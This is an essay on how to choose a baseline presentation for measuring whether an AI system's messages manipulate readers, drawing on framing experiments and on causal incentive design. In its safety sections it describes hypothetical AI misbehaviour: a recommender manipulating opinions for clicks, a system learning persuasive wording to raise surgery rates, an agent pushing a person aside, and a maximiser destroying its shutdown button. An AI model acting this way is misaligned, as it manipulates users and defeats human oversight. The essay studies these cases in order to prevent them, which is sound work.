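# Choosing a neutral baseline presentation for judging whether an AI's message manipulates

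## Why the comparison needs a default presentation

Manipulation is a kind of influence that many people object to even when the manipulator tells no lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that philosophers have often described it as influence that is neither coercive nor simply rational persuasion. It is hard to tell whether an AI system manipulates the people it advises, because a single message usually informs its reader and also influences them through its wording, order or tone. One way to separate the two effects is to ask how the reader would have responded to the same facts presented in a default way, and to attribute any difference to the presentation. This method requires someone to choose the default first, and that choice is hard.

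An AI system asked about an operation can write that 90 of 100 people survive it or that 10 of 100 die. The counts are the same, but people respond to the two sentences differently. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and Sox asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read the outcomes as chances of living, others as chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to those who read the chances of living. Macchi and Zulato, in *Numbers do not add up!* (2021), give the overall shares for the 1982 study: 75% chose surgery when they read that 90 of 100 patients would survive the treatment, and 58% when they read that 10 would die. (Both versions also gave matching figures for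 one year and five years.) When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, the gap was far wider, at 81.3% against 20.0%.

A little notation makes the comparison exact. The *content* of a message, written c, is what the message says is the case, here that the operation kills 10 patients in 100. Its *presentation*, written s, is how the message puts that content: wording, order, emphasis, format and tone. The *response*, Y(c, s), is the expected value of some measured belief or choice among people who read content c in presentation s, for instance the share who choose surgery. If b stands for the baseline presentation, the *presentation effect* is

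Y(c, s) − Y(c, b).

With the 1982 figures, taking the survival wording as s and the mortality wording as b, this comes to 0.75 − 0.58 = 0.17. A net 17 more readers in every 100 choose surgery than under the baseline, but the same message scores zero if the survival wording is the baseline. This calculation assumes that content can be separated from presentation, which is disputed. Macchi and Zulato, for example, argue that the mortality wording led readers to add up death counts that were already cumulative, and that the two versions therefore never communicated the same facts.

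The formula needs a second term because the 75% figure is a level, and a level does not show how much any one cause contributed to it. An effect is a change relative to something. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern causal modelling, makes this explicit in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), where he writes x* for the reference value from which an analyst measures changes in a cause X. His controlled direct effect is the average change in an outcome when X moves from x* to x while all the outcome's other direct causes stay at a chosen level z. Replacing x with s, x* with b and z with c gives the presentation effect.

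The direct effect also depends on the level z. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The treatment has a direct effect if aspirin is held at a positive dose, but none if it is held at zero. Similarly, a phrase that moves many readers when the death rate is 10% might move hardly anyone when it is one in a million, so an analyst has to hold the content fixed at the content of the message being judged.

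### How a default removes an incentive

Researchers in AI safety have used reference values more ambitiously, to design what a system learns to pursue. They use causal diagrams, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if changing the first would directly change the second. A causal influence diagram also marks which nodes are an agent's decisions and which are the utilities it maximises. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proved that in such a diagram with a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility.

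Their example is an algorithm that selects social media posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so there is a path from posts through opinions to reward. The algorithm may therefore earn more by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, this path disappears. The approach has since spread, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists honesty, deception and manipulation among the notions that researchers have defined with models of this kind.

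Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the remedy into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They first mark part of the world as *delicate state*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it and that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might qualify. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its system should reward, so the method leaves the beliefs unscored and removes whatever the system could gain by changing them.

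Alongside the action a under evaluation, the designer names a default action ā and works out the value Z_ā that the delicate state Z would have taken after ā. The designer then scores a by letting it have its real consequences everywhere except in Z, which is set to Z_ā. Since Z_ā is the same for every candidate a, no choice of a can raise the score by way of Z. In the diagram, this removes the arrows that carry the action's influence into Z, so no path runs from the decision through Z to the utility, and by the test above the agent has no incentive to control Z. Up to a constant, the score is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense, which is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen causal routes while the other routes carry their default values.

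In their toy problem, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person, takes the short way and collects 10. If the person's position is instead treated as delicate, and every calculation uses the value "on the path", the short way is worth nothing with or without a push, so the agent goes the long way for 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent does take the short way, because it still responds to the actual value of the delicate state.

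That last feature separates the method from impact penalties, which punish a system for moving people away from a baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, point out that such a penalty gives the system a reason to hold people at the baseline, which might mean keeping a user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to push in either direction. But Farquhar and colleagues stress that an agent with no incentive to change the delicate state can still change it as a side effect. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Their method is safe only where the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it, and they know of no general way to prove stability.

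### From actions to messages

Farquhar and colleagues write about actions in general, but their construction also applies to messages if each action is treated as a pair, content and presentation. Suppose a hospital gives its AI system one point whenever a patient chooses surgery, and patients respond as the 1982 respondents did. Under ordinary scoring, the survival wording earns 0.75 points on average and the mortality wording 0.58, so training favours the survival wording for a reason unrelated to the patient's interests.

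Treating the patient's whole state of mind as delicate would fix this, but the system would then also gain nothing by informing the patient. The fix has to block only the path that starts from the presentation. The content still reaches the patient as it is, but the response is computed as if the presentation had been b. The score is then Y(c, b) whatever wording the system uses. With the mortality wording as b, both messages score 0.58, so the system gains nothing by choosing the one that sways the patient more. If the system then finds a surgeon who loses only 5 patients in 100, the content changes to c′ and the score changes to Y(c′, b), so the discovery can raise the score.

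The system can still influence people through content, including by lying about the death rate, so the designers need a separate check on truth. The objective also doesn't require the system to write in presentation b. A model that picked up the survival wording from its training text may keep using it, because stopping would not improve its score.

### Where the default value comes from

A path-specific effect exists for any default action, but Farquhar and colleagues also train an agent on the effect, and for that purpose "some default actions provide more useful comparisons than others". They suggest three ways of supplying the default value. In the one they consider most principled, the designers simulate what a policy they trust would have done and how the delicate state would have evolved under it. For the surgery message, the trusted policy might be a careful doctor, and b the wording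 that this doctor would have used. The simulation requires a good model of the whole system. Designers who lack one can use a rule for how the delicate state tends to evolve from its previous value, such as a forecast of how patients' views of surgery shift in the weeks after a diagnosis. The crudest method uses a fixed value, such as the initial state, which is reasonable where the designers expect little change. For a message, fixing the patient's beliefs would exclude the effect of the information along with that of the wording, so the closer equivalent is to fix the presentation by using the same sentence for every patient.

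In all three methods, the inserted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's action. If it does, the incentive returns, and if the value follows the real course of events exactly, the objective is the ordinary one again. An auditor can make a similar mistake by letting b follow s. For example, if the auditor uses the system's habitual wording as the default, every habitual message has a presentation effect of zero.

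Farquhar and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of several earlier proposals, including one by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Taylor formalised Olah's idea that the AI should choose an action A to maximise the utility of an outcome C while ignoring the action's effect through some variable B. Her default is unusual because it comes from the AI's own behaviour. The AI's probabilities over actions must be the best available given the odds of B that those same probabilities produce.

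She illustrates this with a shutdown button. Making 10 paperclips causes the button to be pressed, but the AI can destroy the button first and still have time to make 9. If the button stays unpressed, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button is pressed, the AI gets 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button itself and then shutting down, and 0 for anything else. An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and makes 9 paperclips. Under the modified rule, the AI treats the chance of a press as given, and the only stable solution is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. At even odds of a press, each of these actions has an expected utility of 5, while destroying the button has an expected utility of 4.5.

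A reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, proposed a simpler arrangement that uses a second, fixed distribution over actions as the default. A comment on it raised a problem that applies to any baseline. Suppose the fixed default is to act at random, and that humans watching random behaviour would never press the button. The AI will then plan as though nobody will press it, and will make no effort to check whether somebody has. A default that is far from what really happens can therefore remove the incentive but leave the system relying on false assumptions. The hospital would face a similar problem if b were a sentence that no clinic has ever used, because training would reward whatever content matters to readers of that sentence, and no patient reads it.

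### Training a system and auditing its messages

A baseline can serve as part of a training objective, as above, or as a standard for judging messages a system has already sent. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, make a similar distinction, when discussing fairness, between auditing a fixed model and evaluating a training procedure. The same baseline can serve both purposes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how users' preferences would shift if a recommender showed them items at random, and treated those shifts as safe. They used distance from these shifts to evaluate recommenders in simulation, and then as a penalty in training a new one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses its baseline only for an audit, comparing people who talked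 with an AI model with people who read flip cards.

Auditing a single message is easier. Farquhar and colleagues note that over several time steps, experiments generally cannot identify a path-specific effect, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. An auditor of the surgery message can randomly assign patients to read s or b and subtract one group's average from the other's. The difference is an average effect for the group. It doesn't show whether any particular patient would have chosen differently, because each patient can read only one version first.

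The choice of b matters more in an audit than in training. In training, any default that satisfies the independence condition removes the incentive to exploit presentation, although a poor b may teach the system odd things about which content matters. An audit has no comparable guarantee, because its finding is the difference between Y(c, s) and Y(c, b), and a different b gives a different finding. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that baselines of this kind hide value judgements in what look like design choices. They ask what an evaluator should conclude if users would have become more polarised without the system. A recommender that left those users as moderate as before would then be counted as having interfered.

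## The argument that no presentation is neutral

Many people have concluded from research on framing and choice architecture that no presentation is free of value judgements. If they are right, we cannot avoid hidden value judgements by finding a baseline that contains none. Their argument has three premises.

1. Content has to reach the reader in some presentation.
2. Different presentations of the same content produce different responses.
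3. No presentation can claim to be the one without influence.

If all of this is true, an auditor who fixes a baseline b has only picked one influence to compare the others with. The difference Y(c, s) − Y(c, b) then measures how much two influences differ, not the total influence of a message.

It is hard to deny that content needs a presentation. A hospital can avoid choosing words for an operation's death rate only by withholding the rate. The claim that people's responses depend on the presentation is more open to dispute, because critics have reinterpreted the experiments behind it. The claim that every presentation has some influence is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that all presentations are equally far from neutral.

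### How far presentation changes responses

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, they asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of the students who read about lives saved and 22% of those who read about deaths. If the wording about deaths is the baseline, the wording about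 lives saved has a presentation effect of 0.50.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving n lives has a subjective value of √n and losing n lives a value of −√n. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 only about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. In terms of deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 about −16.3, so now the gamble looks better. (The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and adjusts the probabilities.)

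In the lung cancer experiment of McNeil and colleagues, the favourable wording had the opposite effect on risk-taking, drawing people towards surgery, the treatment that could kill them at once. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% preferred radiation when they read survival figures and 44% when they read mortality figures. This gap is 26 points, compared with 17 in Macchi and Zulato's figures for the same study. McNeil and colleagues ran several versions of their materials, so the two sets of figures may cover different groups. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that radiation's advantage seems larger when described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than as raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

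Readers could in principle undo such effects by converting every description of an operation into one common form, but the experiments suggest that people don't do this when they compare options. Tversky and Kahneman compare choice with vision. A white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and circular, because the visual system corrects for the angle and the light. If readers corrected for differences in description in the same way, Y(c, s) would be the same for every s, and any baseline would give the same answer.

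Later experiments have reproduced the disease problem's effect, though at a smaller size. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested it in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and it was one of ten effects, out of 13 tested, that replicated consistently. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave 1,000 Americans a version about loosening COVID restrictions in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about five points, which was not statistically significant. He had changed the wording slightly, to "save 200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the options had equal expected outcomes. It isn't clear that this explains his result, since responses to the version about deaths differed most from the original. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from experiments run that year. None was as large as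 the 1981 result, but most were at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues obtained. An auditor who wants to know how much a phrase moves readers therefore can't take the number from an earlier experiment.

*Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey and colleagues, 2003), a systematic review of research on medical decisions, found 37 articles reporting 40 experiments in which researchers had assigned people to different descriptions of equivalent information. People preferred surgery to other treatments 1.51 times as often when they read about survival as when they read about mortality (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). If 50 people in 100 chose surgery after reading about mortality, about 75 would do so after reading about survival. The effects were less obvious for immunisation and health behaviour. They were also less convincing, though still present, in the better studies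 and in those that examined actual decisions. The results for actual decisions matter for judging AI systems because many people who ask one about an operation are deciding whether to have it.

Not every difference in presentation matters. Two of the effects that Klein and colleagues failed to reproduce concerned incidental features of what people saw. A faint picture of $100 bills behind the page did not make participants more supportive of the existing social system, and photographs containing an American flag did not make them more conservative. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that psychologists once took both such findings and framing effects as evidence that trivial details easily sway people's judgements. Most of the priming findings have since failed to replicate, while framing effects have held up. So the premise about responses is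 true of some presentations and false of others. An auditor probably has to worry about whether b gives deaths or survivors, but much less about the page's background.

### Whether the two frames have the same content

The premise also requires that the content stay the same while the presentation changes. If the two versions of the disease problem tell people different things, the 50-point gap is at least partly due to the content, and a sensible reader might respond differently to each version.

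One way this could happen is that people read a number as a minimum. Someone who says a job needs two people doesn't usually rule out a third. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so people who switch to the gamble when they read about deaths are avoiding a worse programme.

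Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly", and Simmons and Nelson (2013) report his figures in *Exactly*. About 38 people read each version. With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, from 32 points to 16, but a reduction of that size could easily have arisen by chance in so small a sample (p = .293). Simmons and Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also included "exactly" when running the experiment in his classes, and got 63% and 25% from 250 students over two years. Some readers may well take the numbers as minimums, but the framing effect doesn't depend on those readers.

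The sure options are also described less completely than the gamble. "200 people will be saved" leaves the 400 deaths unstated, and "400 people will die" leaves the 200 survivors unstated, while the gamble's description gives both its good and bad outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, built 81 variants by changing which outcomes the descriptions mentioned, and tested them on samples of 906 and 521 people. They found that such changes can amplify, eliminate or reverse the usual pattern, which they say other theories can explain but prospect theory can't. They still found a framing effect when the descriptions in the two versions matched. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions Are Matched and Complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose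 between fully described options, and obtained the same effects. Incomplete descriptions thus explain part of the original result, but people still respond to the frame when the descriptions are complete.

The lung cancer materials have a more serious fault. In the mortality version, people read that of 100 patients having surgery, 10 die during treatment, 32 will have died by one year and 66 by five years. The 32 includes the 10, but in ordinary conversation people expect each new number to add something new. Macchi and Zulato suspect that many readers added the figures, which gives 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients and 101 among 100 radiation patients. Several of their participants complained that the numbers couldn't be right, and some chose radiation anyway because its impossible total was lower. The survival version is less likely to cause this mistake, since the patients alive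 after five years are obviously among those alive after one.

Macchi and Zulato then rewrote the mortality version so that readers who added the deaths would get the right total, with 10 during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. They also made the survival version more explicit. Among students who read the original format, 64.4% chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. Among those who read the new format, the shares were 73.3% and 71.1%. Macchi and Zulato conclude that the framing effect disappears once people understand the numbers.

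This conclusion is a little too strong for the data. Only 45 students read each version, so the 95% confidence interval around the remaining two-point gap runs from roughly −16 to +21, which includes the 17-point gap they report for 1982. Their experiment does show that the format of the figures matters a great deal, because a fall in the gap from 42 points to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. A further study of 430 people, who all read about deaths, supports this. In the cumulative format, 17.0% chose surgery and 51.8% said the numbers were wrong, compared with 68.5% and 11.4% in the format with "more". Nearly half of those who chose radiation in the cumulative format justified it by its long-term results, although surgery leaves 34 patients alive at five years and radiation only 22.

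Such a misunderstanding is hard for an auditor to classify. Every figure in the cumulative version is correct, so its content c is true and identical to that of the clearer version. By the formula, the whole difference in response is a presentation effect. But many readers of the cumulative version came away with a false belief about how many patients die, which is a more specific problem than being swayed by the wording. An auditor can distinguish the two by asking readers what they think the death rate is, as well as what they would choose.

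A speaker's choice of frame may also let readers infer something the words don't state. Researchers call this information leakage, and correcting the numbers can't rule it out. The objection about content weakens the claim that presentation changes responses but doesn't refute it. People still respond to the frame in the disease problem after researchers remove the known differences in content. In the lung cancer problem, however, most of the difference in Macchi and Zulato's samples came from a badly written set of figures.

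### Whether readers make a mistake when they respond to a frame

A reader who responds differently to two frames with the same content may not be making a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought such a reader is mistaken. They defend a principle of *invariance*, which says that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if a person would recognise them, on reflection, as descriptions of the same problem. If Tversky and Kahneman are right, a baseline is easier to justify, because any presentation effect is a sign that something has gone wrong.

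Some philosophers reject the principle for complicated decisions. One of their examples is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. On this view his preferences may still be rational, because each description brings out something that really counts for or against the sacrifice, there may be no common scale for weighing these considerations, and nobody can choose between outcomes without describing them somehow.

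A critic can accept this account of Agamemnon's reasons and still deny that a description should settle what he does. Once Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind, he faces one act, with reasons for and against it. If his decision depended on which description a messenger had used last, the messenger would in effect have decided for him. The example seems to show that a dilemma can remain unresolved under full information, not that it can be rational to let a frame decide it.

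The defence also gives little support to the surgery message. Its proponents accept that people in the classic experiments usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, and usually revise their answers when somebody points this out. "90 of 100 survive" adds no consideration that "10 of 100 die" leaves out. The defence is more relevant to an AI system that describes a tax as paying for hospitals in one message and as reducing people's wages in another. Both descriptions could be accurate, and a reader who had never thought about the hospitals would have gained a reason to support the tax. An auditor who treats every departure from b as distortion would count the reader's response to that reason against the system. A presentation effect is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation when the wording draws attention to a new consideration than when it merely restates a number.

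Knobe gives a different reason to doubt that there is a correct response independent of the framing. He suggests that people have several stable intuitions about the disease problem that contradict one another. The certain programme seems right when they read about lives saved, the gamble seems right when they read about deaths, and it seems obvious that the answer can't depend on the wording. A person can have all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer knows that it is one. If Knobe is right, an auditor looking for the response people would have without any framing may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

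### Whether some presentations are more neutral than others

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case that the way options are presented unavoidably influences what people choose. A cafeteria has to put some dish first. If diners tend to take what comes first, whoever lays out the food affects what they eat, whether or not that person wants to. Similarly, somebody has to choose a default for people who leave a form blank. Other writers have extended the claim from options to information. In *Beyond Nudging*, a study of consumer law, Godi (2019) quotes Judith Lichtenberg, who writes that in the real world "information is always partial and incomplete" and that the line between informing people and nudging them nearly always breaks down.

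Two statements are easy to confuse at this point:

- For any presentation b of some content, another presentation s of it would produce a different response.
- No presentation of that content is nearer to neutral than any other.

The experiments support the statement about responses, at least for content like death rates, but the statement about neutrality doesn't follow from it. Every flat map of the world distorts something, but a map that preserves area is still better for comparing the sizes of countries. Godi makes the same point about food labels, where "some frames are more neutral than others", and recommends labels that give both the percentage of fat and the percentage that is fat-free.

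Someone who thinks all presentations are equally influential can correctly reply that the measurements don't rank them. Swapping the message and the baseline in the 1982 study only changes the presentation effect from 0.17 to −0.17, and neither number shows which wording distorts people's choices. An auditor therefore can't find a neutral baseline by running more experiments of the same kind. To rank presentations, the auditor needs other evidence about how they affect readers.

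Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article contains a case in which such evidence is available. They asked 150 students to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. Adding up each pair gives the following prospects:

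| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share choosing it, decisions shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain, sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 | 3% |

The unpopular combination is better by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined prospects to another 86 people, all of them chose it.

Almost everyone would agree that the combined version serves the reader better here, because it makes plain that one combination beats the other, while the separate version hides this. But an auditor might take the separate version as the baseline, because people usually meet decisions one at a time. With Y as the share who choose the better combination, the combined version would then have a presentation effect of 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. That is far larger than the effect in the disease problem, even though the combined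 version only helps people avoid an error. A large presentation effect can therefore come from a bad baseline as easily as from a manipulative message.

Macchi and Zulato's materials allow a similar ranking. Far fewer people misread the death figures when they are worded as "22 more" than when they are cumulative, so the "22 more" wording is a better baseline for judging an AI system's message about surgery. However, readers can understand "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" equally well, and then questions about the death rate can't rank them. The claim that those two wordings are equally neutral may be true, or at least hard to refute, but it doesn't follow that all presentations are equally neutral.

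The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch are among those who criticise the appeal to unavoidability on moral grounds. They argue that the fact that something always influences a choice doesn't make it acceptable for someone to shape that choice on purpose. The credit card industry provides an example of deliberate shaping. Godi recounts Thaler's 1980 observation that the industry had lobbied for shops to label any price difference between cash and cards as a cash discount rather than a surcharge. Customers would feel a surcharge as a loss, and so be less willing to use their cards. But a shopkeeper who had never heard of the lobbying might write "cash discount" just because the phrase was familiar.

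The two signs would influence customers to exactly the same degree. Y(c, s) depends on what the customer reads, not on why somebody wrote it, so no baseline could show a presentation effect for one sign and not the other. Whether the sender meant to influence customers may well determine whether anyone deserves blame, but an auditor with a single message and a group of readers can't observe it. Intent is easier to detect over many messages. A sender who picks frames for their effect will describe surgery by its survivors and radiation by its deaths when surgery pays better, and will do the reverse when radiation pays better, while a sender who frames things out of habit has no reason to switch.

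The distinction between intended and accidental influence fits AI systems poorly. The hospital system that earns a point for every surgery may learn the survival wording because it leads more patients to choose surgery, even if no person intended that. But the influence is hardly accidental, since the system would probably have learned different wording if the survival wording had steered patients away from surgery. It may be more useful for an auditor to ask whether a phrase's effect helps explain why the system uses it than whether anyone meant to exploit that effect.

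Defenders of Thaler and Sunstein's position can reply to Hausman and Welch that once a cafeteria manager learns that diners take what comes first, leaving the food where it is becomes a choice too, and the manager can no longer call the influence accidental. The same goes for an auditor, because anyone who has read the framing experiments knows roughly which way each candidate baseline sways readers. But a person can know that a choice has an effect without making the choice for that reason. The manager might arrange the dishes to keep the queue moving quickly, and would arrange them the same way if the effect on diners were reversed. An auditor can likewise choose b for reasons unrelated to which messages it will count as manipulative, and can commit to it before seeing any results.

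The argument therefore rules out defending a baseline on the grounds that it has no influence on readers, but it doesn't show that the choice of baseline is arbitrary. An auditor can still prefer a presentation because readers understand it better or because nobody selected it for its effect. For pairs like "90 survive" and "10 die", though, these reasons may not favour either presentation.

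## What a neutral presentation could be

Readers may understand a wording well even though someone picked it for its effect, and a wording that nobody picked for its effect may still confuse them. "Neutral" can therefore mean several things, and at least four of them matter to an auditor who is choosing a baseline b:

1. The presentation leaves readers where they were. If Y₀ is their average response before they read the message, then Y(c, b) = Y₀.
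2. It reveals nothing about the speaker. The speaker was equally likely to choose b whatever the speaker believed or wanted.
3. It gives readers the most accurate beliefs. No other presentation of c produces a smaller average gap between what readers believe and what is true.
4. All sides accept it as fair. Since full agreement is rare, the workable version picks the presentation with the highest approval rate that the sides share.

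These standards can be tested on a contested political question as well as on the surgery message. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, asked a small language model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and kept three of its answers. One leaned towards no, one concluded that the evidence suggested it might be, and one listed arguments on both sides without giving a verdict. These answers differ in content, so a fair test of presentation needs messages that contain the same facts and arguments and differ only in order, emphasis and vocabulary.

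### Leaving readers where they were

Counting a message as neutral if it changes nobody's mind works badly whenever the message contains new information. Suppose that 20% of a group of patients favour surgery before seeing any figures. If they responded like Macchi and Zulato's students, about 22% would choose surgery after reading the confusing cumulative death figures and 71% after reading the clearer ones. The confusing figures would then count as almost neutral because the patients would misread them.

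Stray makes a similar objection about politics. He describes an early 2024 experiment in which people of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden after talking with language models, by up to two percentage points. The models' instructions didn't ask them to persuade, but did ask for their own "subjective thoughts". A developer could repeat this experiment many times and adjust a model until its conversations no longer shifted anyone's vote, but this training would penalise changes of mind made for good reasons as well as bad ones. If the better arguments favoured one candidate, the model would have to hide them, argue against them or lie. Similarly, a message about Gaza could meet the standard only by leaving out any evidence that its readers had not already taken into account.

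The standard is also too easy to pass because Y is an average. If a message made ten patients in every hundred switch to surgery and ten others switch away from it, Y would not change.

A neutral presentation makes more sense for readers who already know the content. A patient who knows that an operation kills 10 people in 100 learns no new figure from the sentence "90 of 100 survive", so if the patient's choice changes after reading it, the wording is probably responsible. An auditor could use such readers to check candidate baselines. However, these readers must have learned the death rate in some wording, which may still be affecting them.

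*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which we can say precisely when a framing shifts nothing. A sender wants to influence a receiver, who has to act without knowing the state of the world. The states occur with true probabilities μ₀. The sender first chooses a framing s, such as an advertising slogan, which gives the receiver a starting belief μₛ. The sender then supplies evidence about the state, and the receiver uses it to update μₛ by Bayes' rule. In the classical model of persuasion, which this one extends, the receiver starts from μ₀. A framing therefore shifts nothing if μₛ = μ₀.

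The definitions don't guarantee that such a framing exists. Suppose 70% of a brand's products are good, and the brand has two slogans. One leads customers to expect that 60% are good, and the other 80%, so neither gives them an accurate belief. Dütting and colleagues also study a continuous version of the model, in which the sender can induce any belief that lies between two others the sender can induce. In that version, some slogan would lead customers to expect exactly 70%. But if every available slogan makes customers too optimistic, even the continuous version has no accurate one.

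A framing with μₛ = μ₀ would also leave beliefs unchanged only in readers who were already well informed. Many patients presumably overestimate or underestimate the danger of an operation before anyone gives them figures, so a framing that brought them to the accurate belief μ₀ would have to change their minds.

A nearly neutral framing may not be good enough for an auditor, because Dütting and colleagues show that a tiny shift in belief can have a large effect on what someone does. In their example, 33% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (Dütting and colleagues swap the guilty and the innocent in their description, but their results fit this version.) If the judge starts from 33%, a recommendation to convict raises the probability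 of guilt to 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.335), or about 49.6%, so the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument nudges the starting belief up to exactly one in three, the same recommendation raises the probability to 50%. The judge then convicts whenever the prosecutor recommends it, in about 66% of cases.

An auditor would find a shift of a third of a percentage point by measuring the judge's starting belief, but a shift of 66 points by counting verdicts. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with the evidence held fixed, jumps like this exist for almost all preferences as long as some piece of evidence is compatible with every state. They matter less for an average like Y, because in a large group of readers with different thresholds, only a few will be that close to their own threshold.

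### Revealing nothing about the speaker

The sender in this model picks the framing before learning the state. The framing therefore carries no information about the state, but it still changes what the receiver believes. In ordinary conversation, people usually choose their words after learning the facts, so their choice of words can be evidence about those facts.

*Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) introduced the term *information equivalent* for descriptions where a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Two descriptions can be *logically equivalent*, meaning that neither can be true without the other, and still not be information equivalent. "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" are logically equivalent, but a patient who hears the first also learns that the doctor chose to mention the survivors.

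Patients can reasonably draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of frame because speakers choose frames in predictable ways. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, starting with experiments by McKenzie and Nelson in 2003. Speakers were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had previously been full, and listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer that it had been. In a medical version, participants read that a new treatment had either a 50% survival rate or a 50% mortality rate. Those who read the survival rate were more likely to infer that an older treatment had a lower survival rate. People tend to mention whichever outcome is more common than they expected, and their listeners seem to know this.

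Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, state the condition formally. Let H be some fact that matters to the listener's choice, for example that this surgeon's patients do better than most. Let P(b | H) be the probability that the speaker uses presentation b if H is true. By Bayes' rule, the listener's odds on H after hearing b are

P(H | b) / P(not H | b) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(b | H) / P(b | not H)].

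The presentation b leaks nothing about H if P(b | H) = P(b | not H), because the last factor is then 1 and the odds stay the same. It leaks nothing that matters only if this holds for every relevant H, including facts about what the speaker thinks and wants.

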